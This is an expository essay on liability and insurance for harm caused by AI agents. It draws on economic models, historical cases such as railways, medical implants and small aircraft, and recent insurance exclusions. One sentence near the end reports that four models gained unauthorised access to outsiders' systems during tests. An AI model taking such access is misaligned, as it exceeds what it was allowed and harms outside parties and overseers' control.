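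Investment in safety can also fall short when the buyers are businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The firms see how much the supplier has invested in safety before they negotiate its fee. Only the firms lose money when the chatbots make mistakes. Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms.

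Tsoy found that minimum safety standards raise investment in safety, but that strict ones cut profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, so it does not apply to catastrophes or failures nobody has imagined.

### Who should pay when the user can check the AI?

Users can often help prevent accidents by checking the output or staying alert, which the discussion of price and liability has so far left out. A rule that makes the developer more careful may make these users less careful.

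De Chiara and colleagues study an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who chooses between a safe course of action and a risky one that may harm a client. The expert can buy advice from an AI tool. The advice is correct unless the tool hallucinates, meaning that it produces a plausible falsehood, in which case the advice is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the advice, which exposes only some hallucinations, and loses reputation if the client comes to harm. The developer can spend money to raise the tool's reliability above a publicly known starting level, but the expert cannot see how much it spends.

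If the expert is liable, they bear all the consequences, so they check the tool's advice and make decisions as society would want, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy. If the developer is liable for harm from the advice, it does invest in accuracy, but the expert can shift the loss to the developer by following the advice, and so often checks too little and takes too many risks. Sometimes an expert who cares about their reputation, and knows they would not bother to check the advice, may refuse to use a tool that would have been helpful.

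Whether it is better to make the expert or the developer liable depends on how reliable the tool already is. When the tool is mediocre, checking prevents a lot of harm, and making the expert liable can be better. Making the developer liable is always better once the tool is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the effort. In De Chiara and colleagues' numerical example, the change comes when the tool's initial reliability is about 65%.

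This seems to support putting the cost on users during early adoption and moving it to developers later, but only where checking is worthwhile. Where it is not, developer liability does at least as well at every level of accuracy. The model therefore supports making lawyers answer for invented citations, which are easy to check, and making the household agent's developer pay from the start for errors that subscribers cannot catch.

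De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the expert checked, which resembles the contract terms that tell users to supervise their agents. Under this rule, experts check too much, partly to protect themselves. But once the tool is good enough that nobody checks, the developer is never liable and stops investing. Better checking can also reduce investment, because a developer that expects the expert to catch its errors has less to gain from preventing them.

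If neither party were liable, the results would combine the faults of both regimes. The developer would not invest, and only concern for reputation would restrain the expert. A successful development risks defence can leave neither party liable, but the model assumes that extra spending always improves accuracy, so it does not cover a flaw that no spending could have found.

#### Users who do not know that they are inattentive

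*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) considers systems such as semi-autonomous cars, which sometimes hand control back to a person. A better system hands over less often, but people pay less attention to it and cause more damage when they have to take over. In the paper's numerical example, the user's cost of effort is 40 at every handover.

| System | Chance that the user must step in | Harm if the user steps in | Development cost | Total expected cost |
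|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Less autonomous | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| More autonomous | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

The more autonomous system is best for society. But a quarter of users are naive, meaning they do not realise their attention is limited and ignore the harm they might cause. To sell to everyone, the manufacturer can charge only for the effort its system saves, which is 16 for the less autonomous version and 32 for the more autonomous one. If users bear the harm, the manufacturer earns 11 on the less autonomous version and 7 on the more autonomous one, so it sells the less autonomous one. If the manufacturer bears the harm, it loses 1 on the less autonomous version and earns 1 on the more autonomous one.

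Full liability therefore seems to produce the better system, but the manufacturer can also change its price. If it charges 42, only the users who understand their limits will buy the better system, and its profit rises from 1 to 2. The quarter of users who are naive will keep driving without help. If development cost slightly more, the manufacturer might not build the system at all.

Under Obidzinski and Oytana's figures, a fully liable manufacturer could also sell the less autonomous system at 26 to the users who understand their limits, and earn 5.5. Obidzinski and Oytana do not work through this option. Society's total cost would be 44.5, compared with 41 when the manufacturer had no liability. Full liability raises the total cost in this example because the manufacturer avoids the customers who undervalue its product.

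That is a real warning about supply, but it assumes that the manufacturer has no competitors, that users can see how autonomous the system is, and that harm occurs only when a human takes over. The last assumption fits a driver who has stopped watching the road better than a household agent that makes the mistake itself. Obidzinski and Oytana also show that if every user understood their own inattention and could reduce it with effort, it would be best for the manufacturer to bear no liability, because the price would already reflect the harm.

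#### Too much autonomy

In both of these models the developer pays at most for the harm that occurs. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, find a reason to charge it more. They study products such as self-driving cars, where the human or the AI can cause accidents that injure third parties, and the AI also carries a small risk of enormous harm. No company could pay for such a disaster, so full liability for it is impractical. Because the developer does not bear all the risk that autonomy brings, it gives the AI too much autonomy.

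Chen and Hua propose raising the developer's liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm. This makes autonomy more expensive and can leave society better off, even if it reduces spending on research. When research reduces the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right level of both autonomy and research. But if a developer can direct its research at the extreme risk alone, no liability rule is fully efficient. The version published in *The Economic Journal* adds that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

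An extra charge for every collision gives a developer a reason to prevent collisions, but little reason to study disasters it could never pay for. Even so, the result supports making developers pay more for accidents, while the defences make them pay less. If developers already escape part of the cost of the worst accidents, a rule that also excuses them from paying for ordinary ones makes excessive autonomy more likely.

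### Learning from the first accidents

The last step in the case for the defences is that using a technology teaches people how it fails, as the explosions of 1866 did for nitroglycerine. Suppose an AI agent causes an accident that costs its victims $10m, and four other developers are about to release agents with the same flaw. Because of the accident, each of them can make a $0.5m repair instead of causing $10m of harm, so the knowledge is worth $38m.

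A developer deciding whether to release the first agent gets none of that $38m, and under strict liability it faces the whole $10m. It may therefore hold back a release from which society would learn a great deal. Supporters of the defences can reasonably argue that somebody should encourage the developer to go ahead.

But the knowledge comes from the accident and its investigation, and would be just as useful if someone compensated the victims. The $38m that everyone else saves would cover the first victims' $10m almost four times over. The argument from learning therefore supports sharing the early losses among those who benefit from the lesson, such as later customers, other developers or the public, rather than leaving them with the people who were hurt. If anything, those people have the strongest claim to a share of the gain, since the lesson depended on their injuries.

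Compensation may also make it easier to learn from accidents. People who expect money report accidents they might otherwise have kept to themselves, and a company that has to pay wants to know the cause. But a company facing large claims may deny that its product failed or settle on confidential terms. A compensation scheme that did not require proof of fault would still encourage people to report accidents, and would give companies less reason to deny or conceal failures.

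The public should not pay for every early accident, however. If a $1m test would have found the flaw, the developer could have learned the same thing without harming anyone, and it will skip the test if someone else pays for the harm. Even when no test could reveal the flaw, making the developer bear a large part of the cost helps. In the earlier example of a gradual release, the developer would still release the agent slowly if it had to pay about 60% of the victims' losses. If it had to pay a smaller share, it would release the agent to everyone at once.

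Someone also has to act on the lessons from failures. In a separate paper on product recalls, Ben-Shahar argues that existing product liability law weakens manufacturers' incentive to study the risks of products already in use. He also finds that heavier liability after a recall makes manufacturers leave dangerous products on the market for longer. A manufacturer that expects a recall to bring more claims has a reason to delay it.

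Developers of online agents receive failure reports from every customer, but they may be slow to read them if the law excuses them for problems the reports would have revealed. The European rule on the period of control is a sensible answer because it withdraws the defence once the reports would have revealed the cause. By then developers would learn very little from another accident, so the argument from learning no longer justifies protecting them.

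## What earlier technologies show

Economic models can show that a liability rule might make developers careless or keep a useful product off the market, but not how often either happens. Other technologies offer some evidence, because courts and legislatures changed what railways, suppliers of medical implants and makers of small aircraft had to pay for, and historians and economists have studied the results.

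### Who paid for the railways

*Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (Gifford, 2018) reports that in the 1890s American railways killed about 6,000 people a year and injured another 40,000. In 1890 the death rate among railway workers was 314 per 100,000. Trains also killed passengers, people in carriages at crossings and children walking beside the tracks.

The legal historian Morton Horwitz argued that American courts subsidised the railways by leaving many of these losses with the victims. In his account, early nineteenth-century law usually made people pay for harm they caused even if they had not been careless. By the 1870s an injured person normally had to prove negligence, so the railways kept money they would once have owed. Horwitz thought this subsidy was politically convenient because a change in legal doctrine attracted much less attention than direct payments. States had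 supported canals with monopolies and borrowed money, but paying the railways directly would have required higher taxes and an open argument about who should benefit. Another historian, Lawrence Friedman, thought that judges shared the general enthusiasm for the railways but had not conspired to help them.

The rules for injured workers fit this account best. In *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad* (1842), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a worker could not sue an employer over an injury caused by a fellow worker's carelessness. It reasoned that workers were as likely as their employer to know of such dangers and as able to guard against them. That may have been true in a small workshop, but a train driver could not watch a switchman miles up the line. Even when this rule did not apply, a worker could lose his case because he had stayed in a job he knew was dangerous or had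 been briefly careless himself.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, rejected the subsidy thesis after reading the injury decisions of New Hampshire and California. He found that courts were reluctant to let economic benefits excuse dangerous conduct and often applied the negligence rules generously to people suing railways. Gifford objects that Schwartz left out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, the main centres of industry and law. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* concludes that Schwartz mostly read the record correctly but overstated the strength of the fault principle. On this evidence, "subsidy" describes the treatment of workers well but is less accurate for everyone else.

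Outsiders could lose, though. American Heritage describes a case in which a court held a careless railway responsible for fire damage to only the nearest buildings. The owners of buildings farther away recovered nothing because the court considered their losses too remote.

Counting cases does not resolve the dispute. Stein cites research by James Hunt on Georgia, where railways won almost 60% of the passenger injury cases that the state's highest court decided between 1865 and 1880, although state law presumed the company was negligent. But a railway would settle the claims it expected to lose, so the cases that reached the highest court were not typical. Most accidents never led to a judgment. *Civil Wrongs*, a study of court records from northern California between 1880 and 1900, found that few accidents led to injury suits and that the parties settled or dropped most of those suits before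 a verdict.

The historians disagree about what judges did and why, which is a separate question from whether the railways needed the help. Gifford thinks the older, stricter rules would probably have discouraged investors. That is plausible, but Gifford infers it from the scale of the injuries and does not measure how much track would have gone unbuilt.

The railways are also a poor precedent for excusing companies that could not have known of a danger. The fellow-servant rule never depended on ignorance, so it survived for decades after the dangers of trains were widely known. A rule meant to help AI developers through the early adoption period could likewise outlast that period unless it has a built-in end. The European development risks defence has one, because it stops applying once the knowledge needed to discover the danger exists.

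### Workers' compensation

Between 1911 and 1921, forty-three states replaced negligence suits over workplace injuries with workers' compensation. An injured worker no longer had to prove that the employer was at fault, and the employer lost the defences of assumption of risk, contributory negligence and a fellow worker's carelessness. In return, workers gave up jury trials and payment for pain and suffering, and could recover only a limited amount of lost income.

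Each side had a reason to accept the bargain. Workers could seldom prove what had gone wrong in a factory full of machinery. Employers expected the fellow-servant rule to disappear, which would have left them facing juries without their best defence. By 1917 the new schemes were receiving more than 350,000 claims a year. According to Gifford, claims increased so much that employers paid more in total than before, even though the average payment was smaller. But their costs became more predictable, because no single accident could lead to an enormous verdict. Gifford also cites an estimate that administration takes 15–20% of the cost of workers' compensation claims, compared with 50–55% in ordinary injury suits.

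This history weakens the claim that companies cannot cope with paying for accidents that were nobody's fault, since they did so when the law limited the size of each payment. But workers' compensation had an obvious payer, the employer, and an obvious measure of loss, the worker's wages. If a household agent's mower injured a neighbour, the developer and the home-services firm would first have to agree which of them should pay. If an agent sent a user's savings to the wrong account, the loss would be even harder to cover, because the amount has no natural limit.

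The bargain also came almost seventy years after *Farwell*, and did nothing for the workers whom the railways had injured in the meantime.

### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

The best evidence that liability can suppress innovation comes from medical implants. In the 1980s the American company Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint, which the FDA approved in 1983 and surgeons regarded as the best available. Several years later the implants began to break up and damage patients' bones. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer.

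Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, record 651 lawsuits against DuPont over implants containing its material, involving 1,605 patients and spouses. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from this business. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Suppliers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants.

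DuPont stopped selling materials for any implant meant to stay in the body permanently, and other large suppliers also withdrew. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many remaining suppliers required buyers to indemnify them and to prove they had enough insurance to do so. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers, whose products had nothing to do with the lawsuits, had trouble obtaining materials.

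Galasso and Luo measured the effect by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, which suppliers still served. They used patents applied for between 1985 and 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants because those products' failures could have distorted the result. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices, and the gap grew as more suppliers withdrew. American companies also fell behind foreign implant makers, which could buy more easily from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials caused the decline, since a general loss of confidence in implants should have affected American and foreign companies alike.

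DuPont and the other suppliers did not reduce their own research on polymers, because implants were a tiny part of their sales. Most of the damage to innovation therefore occurred in a different group of companies from the one that faced the lawsuits.

In 1998 Congress exempted companies from liability if they only supplied materials and had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure does not subtract the harm some of those devices would have done, and a few might have failed as badly as Vitek's. Patent counts also don't measure how safe the inventions are.

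Patients also bore losses, because those who took DuPont to trial got nothing from the company and Vitek was bankrupt. The 1998 Act set up no fund for injured people, whereas the 1986 law on childhood vaccines combined limits on liability with a compensation scheme.

#### Whether AI developers would withdraw

The same problem could arise in AI, because a few large companies supply the models on which many small firms build their products. Galasso and Luo also think it may, because AI's risks are hard to predict and many of the firms that sell to customers are start-ups that could go bankrupt. A developer that earns a few hundred dollars a year from a medical start-up might forbid all medical uses to avoid defending lawsuits when the start-up's product fails.

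But an AI model is not much like a polymer. DuPont sold a raw material and Vitek decided what to make of it, whereas a model makes many of the decisions that cause harm. The developer can also watch how customers use its model, charge more for risky uses and correct a flaw after release. DuPont knew little about what each buyer was doing and could not easily charge implant makers a higher price, because they could have bought the same polymer from somebody else. AI developers depend heavily on the businesses that build on their models, so abandoning most uses would cost them far more than abandoning implants cost DuPont. They are most likely to abandon uses that are both risky and commercially unimportant.

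A state-of-the-art or development risks defence would not have solved DuPont's problem. The law already protected companies that supplied sound materials to a knowledgeable manufacturer, and DuPont won in court, but it had to prove its case repeatedly. Most of its cost came from defending the suits rather than from compensation. An AI developer that had to prove in every case that a flaw was undiscoverable would face the same kind of expense. The implant litigation therefore supports quickly dismissing claims against companies that had no real part in the failure, but gives much less support for excusing the company that designed the failed product.

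### CT scanners after the overdoses

In October 2009 a large medical centre in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. The hospital had changed a scanner's settings a year earlier to get clearer images of blood flow in the brain. Over two years, the *New York Times* published more than twenty articles on this and similar accidents.

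In *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, published by Brookings, Galasso and Luo describe what happened next. They compared patents for radiation safety with patents for other improvements to the same machines, such as image quality. Average patenting in the safety categories more than doubled relative to the others between 2005–09 and 2010–15. Manufacturers added dose displays and alerts. They also revived an older method of constructing images that they had long not used because it was slow and produced images unfamiliar to radiologists. In some applications, this method cut the dose by 80–90%.

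The pressure on manufacturers came from customers. Doctors had tended to underestimate the radiation their patients received, and once they understood it, they were willing to give up some speed and image quality for a lower dose. The FDA found that the two manufacturers had broken none of its rules, and the courts cleared them because the hospitals had set up the machines wrongly, so the episode does not prove that liability makes manufacturers safer.

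The higher-dose image method had dominated the field for thirty years, so a court that defined the state of the art as industry custom would have seen nothing wrong with it.

AI developers can respond faster than scanner makers, since they can update a model without replacing a machine in every hospital. But several conditions that made the market work for scanners are weaker in AI. A hospital can read the radiation dose off a screen, whereas a subscriber cannot see how often a household agent mixes up two numbers. Hospitals are also expert buyers with reputations to protect. They are responsible for their patients, while the buyer of a household agent has no similar duty to look after the neighbour.

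Large manufacturers led the work on scanner safety because they expected to sell the improvements across many products and had more to lose from a bad reputation. This is an advantage of having few suppliers, while the shortage of polymers was a disadvantage. A leading AI developer with millions of customers has similar reasons to invest in safety, provided customers find out about its failures.

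### Why the responses differed

Scanner makers could solve the problem themselves, and doing so made their products easier to sell. DuPont, by contrast, could not make Vitek's implant safer, and its only sure way to avoid another lawsuit was to stop selling.

*Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) gives one reason why liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. Liability rewards a company for developing a product that is safer than its current one and penalises it for developing one that is riskier. If each injury costs the company $1 million, a new product that cuts the yearly chance of an injury from 3% to 1% saves it $20,000 a year on average, while one that raises the chance from 1% to 3% costs it the same amount.

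For AI, this calculation can go wrong when a machine takes over from a person. Drivers and their insurers pay for most accidents in ordinary cars. If manufacturers have to pay for accidents in driverless cars, their liability may rise even though fewer people get hurt. The law would then discourage a safer technology because the cost of accidents had moved to a different party. Charging more for the car could solve this, since owners would need less insurance, but buyers would have to trust that they would save that money.

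Studies of larger groups of companies do not show that liability usually stifles innovation. Viscusi and Moore found that American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs in the early 1980s spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. This is a correlation, and companies with more complicated products might spend more on both insurance and research.

Galasso and Luo's study of medical malpractice has a better design, because it follows changes in state law from 1985 to 2005. When a state capped what patients could win for pain and suffering, medical device patenting there fell by 15% on average. The fall was largest in fields where patients sued doctors most often. The likely explanation is that doctors with less fear of lawsuits buy less equipment that helps them avoid mistakes. The caps did not reduce the number of the most valuable patents, so the loss to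 innovation may have been smaller than 15%.

These results suggest that holding the businesses that deploy AI liable could create demand for safer models, monitoring tools and systems that ask a person to approve risky steps. A home-services firm that had to pay for wrong doses would have a strong reason to buy an agent that checked doses. But this works only if somebody sells such an agent and the firm can judge its quality. A doctor choosing a monitor can rely on far more testing than a firm choosing an agent.

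The most recent study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), covers leading medical device companies. After patients filed product liability suits, the companies they sued and others selling the same type of device became less likely to introduce new products. The effect did not spread to other types of device, and the study found no slowdown in patenting. The companies apparently kept inventing but brought less to market. Patients may have lost useful devices or avoided some bad ones.

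None of these studies covers AI or software companies, so their numbers do not apply directly to AI. An AI developer can release a new version in weeks and withdraw it in a day, so it has options that a device maker lacks. Instead of cancelling a product, the developer can offer it to only a few hundred households or switch off one feature, such as ordering medicines. Litigation might therefore reduce AI releases less than it reduced new medical devices, although a start-up with one product and a single nervous investor could find it just as hard to continue.

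### Old aeroplanes and careful pilots

Small private aircraft last for decades, and until 1994 an American manufacturer could be sued over almost any plane it had ever built. The major companies had been building them since around 1930. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that the industry's liability costs rose 775% between 1976 and 1986, and that this cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Some people also turned to home-built planes, which crash more often.

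If these estimates are right, liability made flying more dangerous by keeping safer planes out of the air. It is hard to tell how much of the collapse in sales lawsuits caused, because the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates.

The danger that people will stay on old products is smaller for AI services that run on the developer's own computers, since the developer can move every customer to the new version at once. The comparison with home-built planes is more worrying, because if liability made commercial agents expensive, some people would assemble their own from free software, with no company to test it, warn them or pay for an accident.

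In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally ended the manufacturer's liability once a small plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the Act to study how owners and pilots behave when they lose the right to sue. A change in liability usually affects both manufacturers and users, so it is hard to tell whose behaviour changed the accident rate. But manufacturers had designed and sold the planes covered by the Act at least 18 years earlier and could do little more to make them safer, so any change in accidents was likely to come from owners and pilots.

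Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. After the Act, the yearly chance of an accident in the planes it covered fell by about 11%, from roughly 7.4 per thousand to 6.6. The fall was about the same size among planes that turned 18 after 1994. When they pretended that Congress had passed the Act in 1987, the effect disappeared, which makes it less likely that planes just become safer at 18. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok gives a figure of 13.6% for the version of the study published in 2012.

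Owners seem to have become more careful. They retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night, when crashes are more often fatal. The evidence on pilots' habits comes from accident reports, which probably include too many careless pilots. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone, reasoning that bad weather strikes careful and careless pilots alike. In those accidents, pilots of planes that had lost liability cover were more likely to have filed a flight plan, worn a seat belt and had the plane inspected within the past year.

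The 11% figure may overstate the safety benefit. The 2008 paper estimated 58 fewer deaths a year by assuming that all types of accident fell equally, but when it separated them, only minor accidents had declined. Tabarrok's later summary reports that major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure also fell. Part of the improvement came from people flying less, which is a loss to anyone who wanted to fly. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the Act, although their members would lose the right to sue, because they were more worried that nobody would build new planes.

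Helland and Tabarrok are cautious about applying their result elsewhere, because aviation has strict rules and pilots have a great deal of safety information. AI is less strictly regulated, and its users know less about its risks. A pilot trains for months and knows that flying at night is risky. A subscriber who lost the right to sue over a household agent could check its payments more often or stop using it for medicines, but would not know which of its tasks were dangerous.

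The study is also least informative about the early adoption period. Its design works only because the manufacturers had finished their work on the planes long before, whereas an AI developer is still deciding how much to test and what to repair. If the law removed a developer's liability for a system it still runs, users might take more care, but the developer would probably take less, and the second effect could easily be larger. The closest AI equivalent of an old plane is a model that somebody downloaded and kept running after the developer had offered a safer one. AI products change so quickly that 18 years would be far too long a time limit on liability. A sensible limit might be months after users receive a clear warning and a free replacement.

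The Act also preserves claims by people who were not aboard the plane, so a homeowner can still sue if an old aircraft crashes through the roof. Taking away the homeowner's claim would not have made pilots more careful. The evidence that pilots became more careful therefore does not support defences that also defeat the claim of the neighbour hit by the mower.

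## Insurance, insolvency and compensation funds

A court award is worth only what the defendant can pay. The neighbour hit by the mower might win in court and then find that the developer has no money. The cost would then fall on the home-services firm, if it has assets or insurance, or on the neighbour's health insurer, a public health service or the neighbour. The last three also bear the cost when a successful defence leaves nobody liable.

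### Developers with little to lose

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court might award. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) treats start-ups selling AI legal services as a classic case and repeats Shavell's explanation that judgment-proof companies disregard any liability beyond their assets.

In the earlier example, an untested agent had a 20% chance of causing $10m of harm, and testing and repair cost $1.1m on average. A developer with only $0.8m in assets cannot lose more than that, so without testing it expects to pay 20% of $0.8m, or $0.16m. It therefore skips testing even under strict liability. If the flaw exists, the victims recover $0.8m and bear the other $9.2m. The developer would need more than $5.5m in assets for liability to make testing worthwhile.

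For a company this small, abolishing the development risks defence would hardly affect safety, because it would raise the company's expected payment by at most $0.16m.

Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof by putting a dangerous activity into a small subsidiary. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small firms had multiplied in hazardous American industries as liability for slow-developing diseases grew.

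Insurance can restore the incentive to test. An insurer that covered the whole $10m and could see whether the developer had run the test would charge at least $2.0m for the untested agent and very little for the tested one, so the developer would save money by testing. But the law would have to require the insurance, because the developer would not voluntarily pay $2.0m to avoid an expected loss of $0.16m. The developer would then have to raise the money for the test from investors or customers, and if nobody provided it, the agent would stay off the market.

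There is evidence that mandatory financial cover works. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites Judson Boomhower's study of a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers obtain financial cover for their environmental obligations. Small firms' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production stopped.

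The problem can reach large developers too. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, estimates that one company can buy at most about $20bn of cover. Based on mid-2025 finances, Trout judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a liability of that size, start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money. Those finances are already out of date. Trout put Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $2bn, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) links to its report of $16.3bn in revenue and a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026. Whether Anthropic could absorb such a liability still depends on its investors.

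### Why insurers find early AI hard to cover

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small amounts of cover, then expand as they learn from claims what to charge. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that this will not work for AI agents. The few claims so far are a poor guide because the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. The worst incidents are also becoming more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025.

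Many firms may also suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about 100 claims a year, or $10m, and hardly ever more than $13m. Suppose instead that all the firms use the same model, and that a shared flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing that loss at every firm at once. The average cost is still $10m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1bn in a year when the flaw causes losses.

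Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so the second case is realistic. They argue that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030, though the lead author's employer sells AI insurance. But they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider. A firm with such a policy would still bear the loss it is least able to prevent.

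One suggested substitute for loss history is to test each agent before covering it and base the premium on the results. This could reward careful developers if the tests resemble real use, but the premium cannot account for failures nobody thought to test for.

### The new exclusions

Until recently, a business that harmed someone with an AI tool could often rely on its ordinary liability policy, which did not mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, and Trout wrote in late 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far.

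Insurers began to close that gap in 2025. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published its generative AI exclusions that July. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports a description of three endorsements by Verisk, the office's parent company. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, where the harm arises out of generative AI. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a firm's products and finished work.

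*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found no state records of these AI exclusions in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A filing allows an insurer to use the wording but does not show how many customers have it in their policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that that number may not be clear until policies come up for renewal.

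Some insurers have gone further. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion that W. R. Berkley filed for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

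The phrase "arising out of" is difficult to apply. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If a later claim can be traced to that estimate, the insurer may refuse to pay. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over coverage.

### How an exclusion returns the loss

Suppose the neighbour's injury costs $80,000 and a court holds the home-services firm responsible. Under an ordinary liability policy, the insurer would pay the neighbour and the firm's lawyers, and the firm would pay a small deductible and perhaps a higher premium next year. If the policy has the broadest exclusion and the mower's wrong boundary came from a generative model, the insurer can refuse to pay either the neighbour or the lawyers.

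The firm then has to find the money itself. It can ask the developer to contribute, but the developer's terms probably cap what it owes at a few months' fees. If the firm can raise only $30,000, the neighbour can collect at most that and bears the remaining $50,000. The exclusion has made the firm judgment-proof, and the neighbour had no say in the firm's insurance.

The effect on safety depends on the firm's wealth. Without insurance, a firm with plenty of assets has more reason to check the agent's work, while a firm with few assets has little more to lose than before. Either may stop using the agent. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI adoption because they worried about errors.

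### Policies written for AI

A separate market now sells cover that mentions AI expressly. Leung and colleagues catalogue 14 such products, including these:

| Seller | What it offers | Availability and published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Backs a seller's guarantee of how well a model will perform | Since 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors | Since April 2025; up to $25m from January 2026 |
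| AIUC | Liability for AI agents, linked to an audit against its own standard | Launched July 2025; $50m |
| Testudo | AI liability, backed by the Lloyd's of London market | Since January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | Since March 2026 |

A limit of $25m would easily cover the neighbour's injury. It would not have covered Tesla's share of compensation in the *Benavides* case, which was about $42.6m before punitive damages. It also would not cover the claims if a flaw injured people in thousands of homes.

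Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the combinations that the public material addressed, about 53% were covered, 20% were excluded and the rest were ambiguous. They coded what insurers advertise, not the wording of contracts, so they treat the 53% as an upper limit.

Small firms may have the most trouble replacing the coverage they lose. Rosanes reports that no "admitted" product, meaning one sold by a state-licensed insurer under state supervision, fills the gap left by the exclusions. By contrast, separate cyber insurance was already on sale when insurers removed cyber risks from general policies. HSB's product suggests that the gap is starting to close, but a firm will look for a new policy only if it knows that its old one has changed.

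### What the largest developers can cover

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Insurance Journal (2025), another source said the figure was much lower, but the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which in this case meant setting aside money from investors to cover claims (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*). Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5bn copyright settlement.

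Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic, in its October 2026 prospectus, confirmed that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement and disclosed that some of its promises to cover other parties' losses have no cap. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Companies list even remote risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. Still, Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of Anthropic's models had already gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests.

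A developer that self-insures has a stronger incentive to take care than one with an insurance policy, because it bears the whole loss. Victims are less secure, however, because investors' money may be gone by the time victims win their claims, and other creditors will want a share of whatever is left.

Governments have met these problems before, with cars, vaccines and nuclear power.

### Compulsory insurance: motor vehicles

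Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and Britain did so in 1930. Vehicle owners fund the system through their premiums. A victim normally still has to show that a driver was at fault, but can then collect from an insurer even if the driver has no money.

How much the victim collects depends on the minimum cover the law requires. California requires only $30,000 per injured person, less than half the cost of the neighbour's injury, while EU law requires at least €1.3m per victim or €6.45m per accident. In Britain, victims of uninsured or hit-and-run drivers can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy.

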